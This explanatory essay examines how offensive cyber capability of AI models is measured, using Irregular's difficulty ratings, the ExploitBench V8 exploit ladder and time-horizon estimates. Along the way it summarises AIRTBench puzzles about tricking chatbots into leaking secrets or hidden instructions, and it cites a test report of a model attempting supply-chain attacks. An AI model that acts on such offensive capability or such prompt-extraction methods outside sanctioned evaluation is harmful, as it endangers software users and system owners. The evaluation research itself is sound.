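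Google DeepMind's framework assesses where AI makes cyberattacks easier, and does not try to rank models on a single scale. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven representative types of attack, including phishing and malware. For each type, they used records of real breaches and expert estimates to identify bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. Evaluators then test how much a model reduces the time, effort or expertise needed at those stages. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation, with a basket of typical attacks in place of a basket of goods.

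The time a model saves an attacker can be added up across the stages of an attack even if skills don't form a scale. An hour saved on reconnaissance is worth as much to the attacker as an hour saved on exploitation, so the total is meaningful as long as a person can do whatever the model can't. If the model works alone, the total is no longer meaningful, because a single stage it can't complete will stop the attack, however much time it saves on the others. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AI mainly gave attackers more speed and scale, and did not yet enable breakthrough capabilities.

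### Do models follow the experts' order?

SOLVE+ rates difficulty for humans, because difficulty for models is a less established concept. A rating that is accurate for humans can be wrong for models, and Irregular itself says it is unclear, even in theory, whether difficulty is similar for the two.

Some published results follow the ratings. Irregular divides its short tasks into five levels based on SOLVE scores. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on challenges from the same company with the same level names, and the model's success rate fell at each higher level. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models improved steadily on easy and medium tasks over 18 months. They scored near zero on hard tasks until mid-2025, then reached about 60% by late autumn.

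This is evidence that AI as a whole reached the hard tasks last. But each point on those curves averages several models, and the models and their harnesses changed over time, so the curves can't show whether individual models acquired skills in the same order. Irregular also uses the five levels for network and evasion tasks, although the published version of SOLVE covers neither network simulations nor evasion.

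The results are less orderly on FrontierCyber, Irregular's newest benchmark. Its challenges involve attacking real products, such as phones and databases, in which nobody has planted a flaw. Nobody knows the solution in advance, so SOLVE can't rate them. As Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains, the company instead predicts difficulty from features such as the complexity of the system and how closely security researchers have already examined it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for two OpenAI models:

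| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

Sol did almost equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges. Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the rest, but it also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. That reversal could be luck. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding, 2026) lists 226 challenges, seven of them Elite. Even if the other 219 were split evenly between Medium and Hard, a gap of nine points or more would arise by chance about one time in six.

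The Elite label has slightly better support. If Elite challenges were no harder than Hard ones, Astra would have failed all seven about 3% of the time, and Sol 27% of the time. Neither model's results suggest that the experts can tell Medium from Hard. A single scale is still possible, because Astra did better than Sol in every band where either succeeded. The tasks may have a consistent order of difficulty for models, even though the experts failed to predict it.

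Irregular treats its predictions as provisional and checks them against models' solutions and partial progress. It cautions that difficulty changes as vendors fix flaws and researchers publish new ones. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and 34 of 226 (15%) in the later report.

The FrontierCyber article also states that "a model's capability is the highest difficulty level it can reach". By that rule, a single success would have put the old Gemini model at the Hard level, despite its failures on easy challenges. Irregular partly avoids this mistake by recommending that evaluators judge a model on the whole set of challenges rather than on any single result.

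### Different skills behind the same total

Even an accurate difficulty rating can hide differences in the skills that scenarios require. Suppose two scenarios both score 5.0 on SOLVE+. One is short and technical, with steps that combine to 4.8 and a planning score of 1. The other has easy steps that combine to 3.0, but a planning score of 10. A model that is good at exploitation but weak at planning might pass only the first, while a model with the opposite strengths might pass only the second. Reading a model's level from the total therefore assumes that strength in one skill makes up for weakness in the other.

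Some real models have uneven profiles of this kind. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular rates the model as roughly equal overall to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 had comparable technical depth on short tasks but solved none of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, where the other three did better.

Irregular's short tasks show a similar split between skills. The table lists the average success rates of four OpenAI models, taken from the two reports above and Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, which covers GPT-5.2-Codex. Sol appears twice because its figures differ between reports.

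| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later report | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Evasion means avoiding detection by security tools. Success at evasion stayed at about half, while success at the other two skills rose from about 80% to 100%. If evasion tasks were simply harder versions of the others, we would expect success at them to rise too as the models became stronger. In item response theory terms, the evasion tasks have a discrimination close to zero. Evasion may be a separate skill that these models have not improved at, or the outcomes may depend largely on chance. In either case, a model's score on the other tasks would be a poor guide to its evasion score. However, the set of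 tasks may have changed since GPT-5.2-Codex, and all four models come from one developer.

GPT-5.5 and Sol each solved all 22 short tasks at least once, but Astra, the strongest model, solved only 20. The two tasks it never solved must both have involved evasion, because Astra had a perfect average in the other two areas. If all three models were given the same 22 tasks, Astra failed two that weaker models had solved. With success rates near 50%, this could easily be luck if each model had only a few attempts per task.

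### Ratings before any model succeeds

Experts can rate how hard a task is before any model passes it, which statistical analysis can't do. People who write safety rules need to describe a dangerous level of skill before a model reaches it, and a common rating scale lets them do so. It also lets evaluators compare two sets of tasks even if no model has attempted both. If both sets contain tasks rated 7, failing one of those tasks should mean roughly the same thing in either set, provided the judges applied the scale consistently.

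Ratings of human difficulty are also useful even if the order of difficulty is different for models. Irregular suggests reading a SOLVE+ score as an estimate of uplift, the difference between what a person could do alone and what they could do with the model's help. If a model can complete a step that normally requires an expert, a novice who uses it has expert help with that step, even if the model can't complete the easier steps.

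This argument works better for single steps than for a model's overall level. A novice with an expert exploit writer still can't carry out an expert attack if the defenders notice the intrusion at once. The ratings also have the least evidence for the hardest tasks. One of the 16 puzzles in Irregular's human comparison went unsolved, and only a few teams solved some of the others. SOLVE can't rate the search for unknown flaws, which is among the abilities that worry developers most. The only published evidence from models for FrontierCyber's Elite label is that two models failed the same seven challenges.

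## A graded test of exploit building

*ExploitBench* gives AI models credit for partial progress, so it can show how close a model came to succeeding, which a pass-or-fail test can't. Lee and Brumley took 41 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and graded how far nine models got towards using each bug to take control of V8. This is the most explicit ladder of cyber skills published so far, and it comes with model results for every step. Brumley wrote in a post for the security company Bugcrowd that he wanted data because some articles had claimed that Claude Mythos Preview meant the end of human application security, while others had called it overhyped.

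### How the test works

The developers of V8 had already fixed all 41 bugs. The model receives the faulty version, the fix and a short description of the bug, and has to work out what an attacker could have done with the bug. V8's normal defences stay on, including a sandbox meant to contain the damage if part of the engine is compromised. Each run lasts at most 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than cost or time to avoid penalising models with expensive or slow providers.

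A program checks for 16 separate results in five tiers:

- reaching the faulty code (2 results)
- triggering the fault (3 results)
- limited control, inside the sandbox (4 results)
- wider control, beyond the sandbox (5 results)
- full control, ending in code execution, where the model runs code of its own choosing (2 results)

A model reaches a tier when it achieves any one of that tier's results. To rule out lucky guesses, the program tests each claim of control three times under randomly changed conditions and gives credit only if the attack works every time. No AI model takes part in the grading.

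Each model had three runs at each bug, and the headline counts combine the best results from those runs. The counts therefore show what a model can do at its best but overstate how reliably it does it. On the bugs where Mythos Preview executed code at all, it typically did so in two of the three runs.

Published accounts differ on who carried out the runs. Lee and Brumley state that Anthropic provided free access to its models but had no involvement in the measurements. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and sent the results and full records to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. The disagreement probably matters little for the scores, since a program did the grading, but the best result in the study came from an Anthropic model that was not publicly available.

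### Results by tier

The table shows how many of the 41 bugs each model reached each tier on in the main condition. Every model in that condition had the same harness and no coaching. The last column counts only code execution.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the fault | Limited control | Wider control | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
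| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model's counts fall from tier to tier until they reach zero, as they would if the skills formed a single ordered scale. The first column is of little use, because the fix shows the model where the faulty code is. GPT-5.5 came closest to joining Mythos Preview at the top. On one bug it took control of what the program would do next, but it executed its own code on that bug only when it ran in OpenAI's Codex tool. Both results belong to the highest tier.

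The models also rank in much the same order in each column. A single ability would produce this pattern, but the tiers alone don't guarantee it, because two models can both move up the tiers in order and still differ in which steps are hardest for them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most noticeable exception to the ranking. It triggered fewer faults than GPT-5.5 (23 to 27) but gained limited control on more bugs (16 to 13). It never gained wider control, which GPT-5.5 did twice. Kimi K2.6 triggered more faults than GLM 5.1 but never gained limited control, which GLM 5.1 did on three bugs. If these differences are real, triggering a fault and turning it into control are partly separate skills. But two models of equal skill could easily differ by three or four bugs out of 41.

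### The step out of the sandbox

The counts also show that exploit building gets harder at the step from limited to wider control, which Cheng and colleagues call the next "capability cliff". The five public models that gained limited control did so 54 times in total, and went on to wider control in only two of those cases. Mythos Preview gained limited control 35 times and went on to wider control in 21 of them.

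Lee and Brumley put Mythos Preview's probability of escaping the sandbox at "essentially 1", but their own table gives 60%. They seem to have looked only at the 21 bugs where the model gained wider control, which required escaping the sandbox. The rate per run is even lower, since 99 runs reached limited control and 41 reached wider control. The sandbox therefore stops the best model quite often too. Mythos Preview went on to execute code on 18 of the 21 bugs, so leaving the sandbox was harder for this model than the final step.

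A cliff could mark the point where a new ability becomes necessary, or it could equally be a task on which a modest rise in a single ability makes a large difference. Telling these apart would require several models of middling strength on the far side of the cliff, and this study has only one model that crosses it regularly.

Lee and Brumley argue that the public models stopped because their reasoning was limited, not because they ran out of turns. Their main evidence is that the runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. They add that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, so a larger budget would help little. Their figures don't support this second point. Mythos Preview needed an average of 63 turns to reach the faulty code, 139 to gain limited control and 206 to gain wider control, counting only the runs that got that far. The average of 206 is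 close enough to the limit of 300 that some slower runs may have been cut off.

### Why the design favours a ladder

Several features of the test would make the counts fall even if the tiers required unrelated skills. The most important is that earlier results usually make later ones possible, as in the triathlon race. For example, a model with no control inside the sandbox has little it can use to break out. The 16 results on one bug are also far from locally independent, so the test provides much less evidence than 41 × 16 separate tasks would.

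A model also keeps credit for any result it earns in a run, even if its later attempts can't reproduce it. The headline counts then merge the three runs. If a model triggered a fault in its first run and gained control without triggering one in its second, it would appear in the combined record to have progressed from one step to the next.

A run ends as soon as the model executes code, on the reasoning that a security professional would regard all the lower results as following from that. The model then has no further chance to earn any lower result it has missed. Such a gap would be weak evidence against the ladder, because the model may never have tried for that result.

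Lee and Brumley write that each tier "strictly enables the next", but their instructions let models pursue a higher tier without completing every lower one. In their detailed example, a run by Mythos Preview, the model earned credit for limited control before earning it for triggering the fault.

Tier totals can't show how often this happened. A model that triggers 27 faults and gains limited control on 13 bugs may have triggered the fault on all 13 or on none. But Lee and Brumley's results website lists the highest tier each model reached on each bug. GPT-5.5 reached the triggering tier or higher on 29 bugs, but the paper credits it with triggering only 27 faults. If the website and the paper use the same runs, GPT-5.5 must have gained control on the other two bugs without getting credit for triggering the fault. Their counts for limited control and for the top tier match for all nine models,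 which suggests that the runs are the same.

The same comparison gives three skipped steps for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two for GLM 5.1, one for Mythos Preview and none for the other models. In total, the models skipped the triggering tier in 8 of the 89 cases where they gained limited control or more. If the two tiers were unrelated, we would expect about 47 such cases, so the scalability coefficient H for this pair is 0.83, which is very high by Mokken's convention. But linked steps push H towards 1, so the high value is weak evidence of a common ability. The eight exceptions are more informative because they show that the triggering step isn't strictly necessary.

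They probably reflect the grading more than the models. Some bugs seldom cause a crash. A bug in V8's compiler, which translates a web page's code into machine instructions, may produce wrong instructions without setting off the checks for triggering. A model could understand such a bug perfectly and get no credit for triggering it. For such bugs, the second tier is a poor measure of progress, and a ladder without it would fit the results better.

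### Comparing bugs with one another

We have to compare results across bugs to learn whether one ability accounts for success on different tasks. If we treat "gained limited control on this bug" as one item per bug, the website's grid becomes a response matrix with nine models and 41 items. No step in one bug depends on a step in another, so the test's design can't create an order among these items.

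The models' successes overlap a great deal. Sonnet 4.6 gained limited control on ten bugs, and GPT-5.5 did so on all ten. By chance, they would have shared about three. GPT-5.5 also succeeded on 11 of the 12 bugs where Opus 4.7 did, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every bug where any public model had. This overlap is close to Guttman's pattern and is better evidence for a common scale than the falling counts within each bug.

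Gemini 3.1 Pro fits a single scale less well. It gained limited control on at least six bugs where GPT-5.5 didn't, and GPT-5.5 did so on at least three where Gemini didn't. Coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about half the time, so the imbalance doesn't suggest that Gemini is better overall at this tier. It is harder to explain by chance why each model succeeded on several bugs where the other failed. GPT-5.5 was fairly consistent, gaining limited control in 31 of 39 runs on the 13 bugs where it ever succeeded. But that average includes bugs where it succeeded in only one of three runs, and a model can easily fail three times by chance on bugs like those. More runs on the bugs where the models differed would show whether chance explains the differences.

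The bugs' order of difficulty also changes at higher levels of the test, so a bug that is easy to begin exploiting is evidently not always easy to exploit fully. Mythos Preview executed code on 7 of the 13 bugs that were easiest for GPT-5.5, those where it gained limited control (54%), and on 11 of the other 28 (39%), a difference well within chance. Those 11 include three bugs where GPT-5.5 hadn't even triggered the fault.

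A single scale is still possible. One ability could explain performance on two bugs even if limited control were easier on bug X and code execution were easier on bug Y. But a single difficulty rating per bug would mislead. Rating the 41 bugs by how far the public models got would have predicted Mythos Preview's complete exploits poorly.

Human experts had trouble with such predictions too. In one case, Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed a plan of attack and dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos Preview carried it out. Public exploits for that bug had worked only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the model's version worked almost every time.

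### Which bugs the models could exploit

Lee and Brumley found that the type of bug predicted how far the public models got. The models did best on a group of bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser. The models got no control from compiler bugs. The paper's explanation is that the WebAssembly bugs are fairly self-contained, so a model that has the fix can reason about the problem from start to finish. To exploit a compiler bug, a model has to follow the code through several rounds of optimisation and keep track of when each happens.

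The type of bug mattered much less for Mythos Preview. Of its 18 successes at code execution, six were on WebAssembly bugs, three on bugs in the compiler family and nine on bugs from what the paper calls a historical cohort. WebAssembly bugs made up 36% of the runs in the paper's comparison of bug types and 33% of these successes, while compiler bugs made up 22% and 17%. Neither type is clearly over-represented, although 18 successes are few for such a comparison. The historical cohort also seems to be defined by when the bugs were collected, so its nine successes can't be used to compare types.

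Compiler bugs may require the same ability as WebAssembly bugs but be harder, with Mythos Preview having enough of that ability to handle both. Or they may require a separate skill that Mythos Preview has and the public models lack. Either interpretation would explain Lee and Brumley's results, in which Mythos Preview did well on both types and no public model did well on compiler bugs. A public model that did well on compiler bugs and badly on WebAssembly bugs would be evidence for a separate skill, but none of the eight fits that pattern.

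Mythos Preview strongly influences any scale fitted to these results. It is far ahead of the other eight, so the items look well ordered wherever it succeeds and the others fail. Without it, almost no results would remain above limited control, and the only evidence for a common order among the higher tiers would be two bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained wider control.

### Later results

Newer models show the same general pattern. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, applied the test to Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026. Kimi K3 scored 32% and the older GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full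 ability. Kimi K3 executed code on none of the 41 bugs, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. The institutes also used this test alone to place Kimi K3 in a wider ranking of cyber ability.

The research group Epoch AI explains that the leaderboard's score is the average share of the 16 results that a model achieves, so these percentages are not rates of successful attacks. A model that reached and triggered every bug, but never gained any control, would get 5 of the 16 results each time and score 31%. A model that achieved all 16 results, including code execution, on 13 bugs and none on the other 28 would score 32%, but it would be far more dangerous. No tested model has a profile like the second one, because almost all of them reach the faulty code nearly every time. Still, it helps to know when interpreting Kimi K3's score of 32% that it includes no code execution.

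Leading scores have risen since Mythos Preview scored 68% in the main condition. Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports 78% for Claude Mythos 5. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on this test and almost all its other cyber tests. The test can still measure further improvement, since leading models fail to execute code on about half the bugs. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that many of the older benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated and might have hidden how much better Mythos Preview was at building exploits.

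Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. This may mean that the two skills improve separately, or only that exploitation is harder and Opus 5 hasn't reached that level. *ExploitBench* gives the model the flaw's location, so it measures only exploitation.

### From one task to a general ability

Lee and Brumley write that each step of their ladder requires different reasoning and different technical skill. They don't claim that the ladder measures a single ability, and their description comes closer to saying that it doesn't. The ladder orders the steps by prerequisite and by growing danger. This is useful because it shows where a model stops, which a pass-or-fail result can't. A developer can learn, for example, that a model can trigger faults in V8 but can't leave the sandbox.

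The order of steps within a bug can't show that one ability lies behind them all, because a model that was excellent at gaining control but poor at triggering faults would usually stall early. Evaluators could look for such models by starting some runs with the fault already triggered. *ExploitGym*, a larger benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, does roughly that. It gives the model an input that demonstrates the flaw and asks for a working exploit, on 898 bugs in V8 and other software. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. These results can't show whether a model that rarely triggers faults might be good at exploiting them, because Opus 4.6 isn't one of the nine models in the *ExploitBench* table, and *ExploitGym* uses different harnesses, a two-hour limit and weaker defences. A better check would be to run Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 with the fault already triggered and everything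 else as in *ExploitBench*, since Kimi triggered more faults than GLM but only GLM gained any control.

The comparison across bugs is more favorable to a single scale, but all 41 bugs are in one program, V8. Exploiting one V8 bug is much more like exploiting another than it is like scouting a target, moving through a company's network or avoiding detection. A common order among the bugs would support a scale of skill at exploiting browser engines, but *ExploitBench* has no tasks that could show whether a model's place on that scale predicts its performance at the other stages of an attack.

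## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

Evaluators can time a person on any cyber task, so human working time gives them a single unit for tasks as different as those involving a browser bug, a cipher or a company network. METR, a research non-profit, introduced a method based on this unit in 2025 to track how well AI models write software, and other groups soon applied it to cyber tasks. The method gives each model a time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

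### From timed experts to a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimated human working times for 228 software tasks. About four engineers typically attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, sometimes because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

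Each AI model then attempts the tasks, ideally several times, and the analyst fits a curve to its results. If t is the human time in minutes, the usual curve is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(α - β log₂ t)))

Here α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly success falls each time task length doubles. For example, a model with α = 3 and β = 0.6 would pass 95% of one-minute tasks, 50% of 32-minute tasks and 15% of four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is therefore 32 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about six and a half minutes, so horizons are comparable only if they use the same success probability.

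This is close to the Rasch formula, with human time in place of the task's difficulty. Item response theory normally estimates a task's difficulty from the results of the models that attempted it. The horizon method instead orders tasks by how long they take people and assumes that this order holds for models too. The curve requires only that models do worse on average at tasks that take people longer. To treat a horizon as a level of skill, so that a model with a two-hour horizon can do whatever a model with a one-hour horizon can, we also have to assume that models find individual tasks hard in much the same order.

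METR's original version also gives each model its own β, so two models' curves can cross, with one model better at short tasks and the other at long ones. Nguyen and Fithian compared this with a version in which all the models share one β, an idea from METR's later research. The shared version predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. This suggests that on software tasks the ranking of models is much the same at every task length, at least on average.

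### Estimates for cyber tasks

*Cybench* (2024) used human time as a measure of difficulty before METR did. It records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which ranges from minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. When it was published, the best models, working without hints, had solved only puzzles that took the fastest human team 11 minutes or less. We would expect this if models and people found the puzzles hard in roughly the same order, but it doesn't show that the models solved all the quicker ones.

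In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, which he described as a rough research note, Peters (2025) made an early attempt to turn human working times into horizons. He combined 552 tasks from five sets, with human times from half a second to 25 hours, and tested nine models released between 2019 and June 2025. The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every five months.

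Unexpectedly, OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model, had a slightly longer horizon than the larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters found no obvious errors in the logs and suspected chance, since each model had tried each task only once and o4-mini had solved just a few more tasks. Another possible explanation is that o4-mini, which Peters used to grade the answers to 362 of the tasks, graded its own answers too leniently.

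A smooth curve can also mislead, as it could in Peters's data. The 362 tasks that o4-mini graded were short terminal commands, most of which take people less than a minute. Every task longer than ten minutes was a capture-the-flag puzzle. A model that was good at terminal commands and poor at puzzles would have produced a curve that fell with human time, even if length had nothing to do with its failures. Peters also entered a zero for GPT-2 and GPT-3 on all 190 puzzles without running the models. The zeros are almost certainly right, but they make part of the order in the data an assumption.

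The human times were also weak, because only the 40 Cybench puzzles had recorded times and Peters estimated most of the others with help from AI. In a discussion of the post, he agreed with a reader that the fastest team's time is shorter than a typical expert's, which would make the models' horizons look too short. He later described plans to add tasks based on real software flaws, repeat the runs and pay a professional for better time estimates. Peters wrote that the purpose of horizons is to give policymakers a figure they can understand.

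Peters reports in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Lyptus's 2026 study used seven task sets, including the five from the first study, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the times for 291 tasks. Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. The 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

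Reported time horizons rose from six minutes in mid-2025 to 3.2 hours in February 2026, a 32-fold increase in about eight months. At Lyptus's rate of doubling, they would have risen less than threefold. Most of the increase must therefore come from changes in the tasks, the human times and the test set-up, so horizons from different studies are not on a common scale, even though all of them are in hours and minutes.

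The token budget alone has a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the model's budget from two million to ten million tokens. On the study's trend, an increase that large would take ten months.

AISI calculates 80% horizons from its own set of short cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and in May it reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the revised one. When AISI left out one model at a time, the revised doubling time stayed between 4.1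 and 5.0 months.

AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Estimates can differ considerably even within one institute. AISI put the human time for its simulated corporate network at 14 hours in one publication and about 20 hours in another.

### The ceiling and the token cap

The time horizon method needs tasks that the model fails. If a model passes everything, the results don't show where its success rate starts to fall, and the estimated horizon has no upper limit. Some models are close to passing all of AISI's tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them.

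Six tasks are too few to show much about long tasks in general. A model that could solve only four-fifths of tasks that long would still have about a one-in-four chance of solving all six in a random sample. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample might include long tasks that are harder or easier for models, and that it has few human completion times for the six it uses.

AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, it says, success rates are so high that it can't calculate horizons. But the cap also makes the horizon depend partly on how many tokens a model needs. GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so its earlier failures there were due to the token limit rather than a missing skill.

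The token cap can also create the order that the method assumes. Tasks that take people longer probably also usually require more steps, and therefore more tokens. If a model has all the skills the tasks require but sometimes runs out of tokens, it will fail mostly on long tasks, and its success rate will fall smoothly as human time increases. A capped horizon is still a reasonable way to compare how much models can do with a fixed amount of computing, but it is weaker evidence that cyber tasks form a natural scale than the smooth curves suggest.

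AISI has also compared models without calculating horizons, using average success rates on 70 narrow tasks in July 2026, with the same cap and five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the most capable models released four months before it at all four levels of difficulty. A single scale would predict similar results at every level, although the models may still have passed different tasks within each level. Calculating horizons for newer models, such as the two that solved AISI's hardest cyber range, would require tasks much longer than AISI's 12-hour maximum.

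### Where people and models disagree

*AIRTBench* gives examples of the mismatch AISI has observed between what people and models find hard. Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *AIRTBench*, tested 12 models on 70 puzzles about attacking AI systems, such as tricking a chatbot into revealing a secret. Most models had ten attempts at each puzzle. The security company Dreadnode had already offered the puzzles to the public, so for 27 of them the paper also reports how people did. Seven of these show how loosely the two orders match:

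| Puzzle | People who solved it | Average human time | Models that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| pieceofcake | 90% | 0.5 hours | 9 |
| extractor | 28% | 19 hours | 1 |
| extractor2 | 22% | 50 hours | 0 |
| mumble | 54% | 128 hours | 9 |
| squeeze2 | 43% | 182 hours | 7 |
| turtle | 6% | 1,297 hours | 3 |
| brig1 | 6% | 2,440 hours | 0 |

Nine models solved mumble and only one solved extractor, whereas the human times would suggest that extractor is much easier. But the times in the table are poor measures of work. An average of 2,440 hours is more than a full working year, so the figures probably count all the time between opening a puzzle and solving it, including nights and holidays.

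The share of people who solved each puzzle is a better guide than the time they took. Across all 27 puzzles, its rank correlation with the number of models that solved them is 0.82. The correlation for human time has the expected sign but is considerably weaker, at -0.57. Puzzles that are hard for people therefore tend to be hard for models too, and much of the apparent mismatch comes from using time as the measure. Time may be the weaker measure partly because the average includes only people who succeeded. A puzzle that most people give up on can have a short average time if the few who solve it are quick. METR's averages also leave out failed attempts, although paid engineers are less likely to leave a task for a month.

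Llama 4 17B, one of the weakest models in the test, succeeded in only 1% of its runs. It never solved the very easy pieceofcake, but it did solve turtle, which 94% of the people who tried it failed to solve. This is a large violation of the difficulty order, but weak evidence of a special skill. A lucky guess seems more likely, because Llama solved turtle only once in ten attempts and took about 18 seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro took roughly 9 and 18 minutes.

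Of two puzzles about extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions, only DeepSeek R1 solved one and only Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the other, each in one of ten attempts. Dawson and colleagues take this as a sign that models have different strengths. But a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so the other models may have been just as capable.

Another result is harder to explain by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model overall, solved a puzzle called miner in five of its ten attempts, and no other model solved it. Claude has no recorded success on puppeteer4, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker o3-mini both solved. People found miner much harder than puppeteer4; 13% solved miner, while 60% solved puppeteer4. If Claude had been as good at puppeteer4 as it was at miner, its chance of failing ten times in a row would have been about one in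 a thousand. The paper's table omits one success that its text mentions, so other successes may be missing too, but this looks like a real difference between skills.

Most of the results are more orderly. Average success fell from 32% on puzzles rated easy to 11% on medium ones and 2% on hard ones. Claude led in 10 of the 13 puzzle categories, and Dawson and colleagues conclude that general reasoning ability carries over between kinds of attack. A single scale would explain most of this pattern, with a few exceptions such as puppeteer4, but human time would be a poor measure of position on that scale.

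### How human time converts into difficulty

Even where human time predicts difficulty well overall, a given increase in time may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian examined this using METR's results for 26 models. They gave each model one ability and each task its own difficulty, so two tasks that take people equally long could differ in difficulty. They estimated the relationship between time and difficulty from the data, without assuming it was a straight line.

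The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Software tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 could therefore take a much smaller improvement in ability than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

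Cyber tasks may not have the same flat stretch, but some cyber horizons fall in that range. The best models Peters tested had horizons of six minutes, and AISI estimated 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 80% reliability. Peters and Lyptus adopted METR's method, which assumes a straight line and so would not reveal a flat stretch. If there is one, part of the rapid growth in cyber horizons would reflect modest gains in ability.

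Horizons are sensitive to the slope β. If a new version of the model with α = 3 and β = 0.6 passes 65% of 32-minute tasks instead of 50%, its horizon doubles from 32 to 64 minutes. If success fell much more slowly with human time, with β = 0.1, the same improvement at 32 minutes would raise the horizon to 34 hours, a 64-fold increase.

Office work shows a similar pattern. Clark describes a study by MIT researchers of 3,000 text-based tasks from many occupations, in which AI models' success rate fell surprisingly little as tasks got longer. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the length of task that leading models completed half the time rose from three or four hours to a week. The researchers still call the improvement gradual, like a rising tide, because success rates increased across tasks of all lengths at once. In such a case the horizon exaggerates the change,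 and the success rate is more informative.

Human time may distort the distances between models on METR's tasks, but it hardly affects their order. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, their estimates for the leading models matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996.

### Why a good fit can hide several abilities

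A time horizon depends only on how many tasks of each length a model passes, not on which ones. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks involve web security and half involve compiled programs. One model passes nearly all the one-hour web tasks and almost none of the one-hour program tasks, and another does the reverse. Both have a 50% horizon of one hour. If their success on the tasks they are good at declines with length in the same way, the same curve will fit both, although the two models pass almost none of the same tasks.

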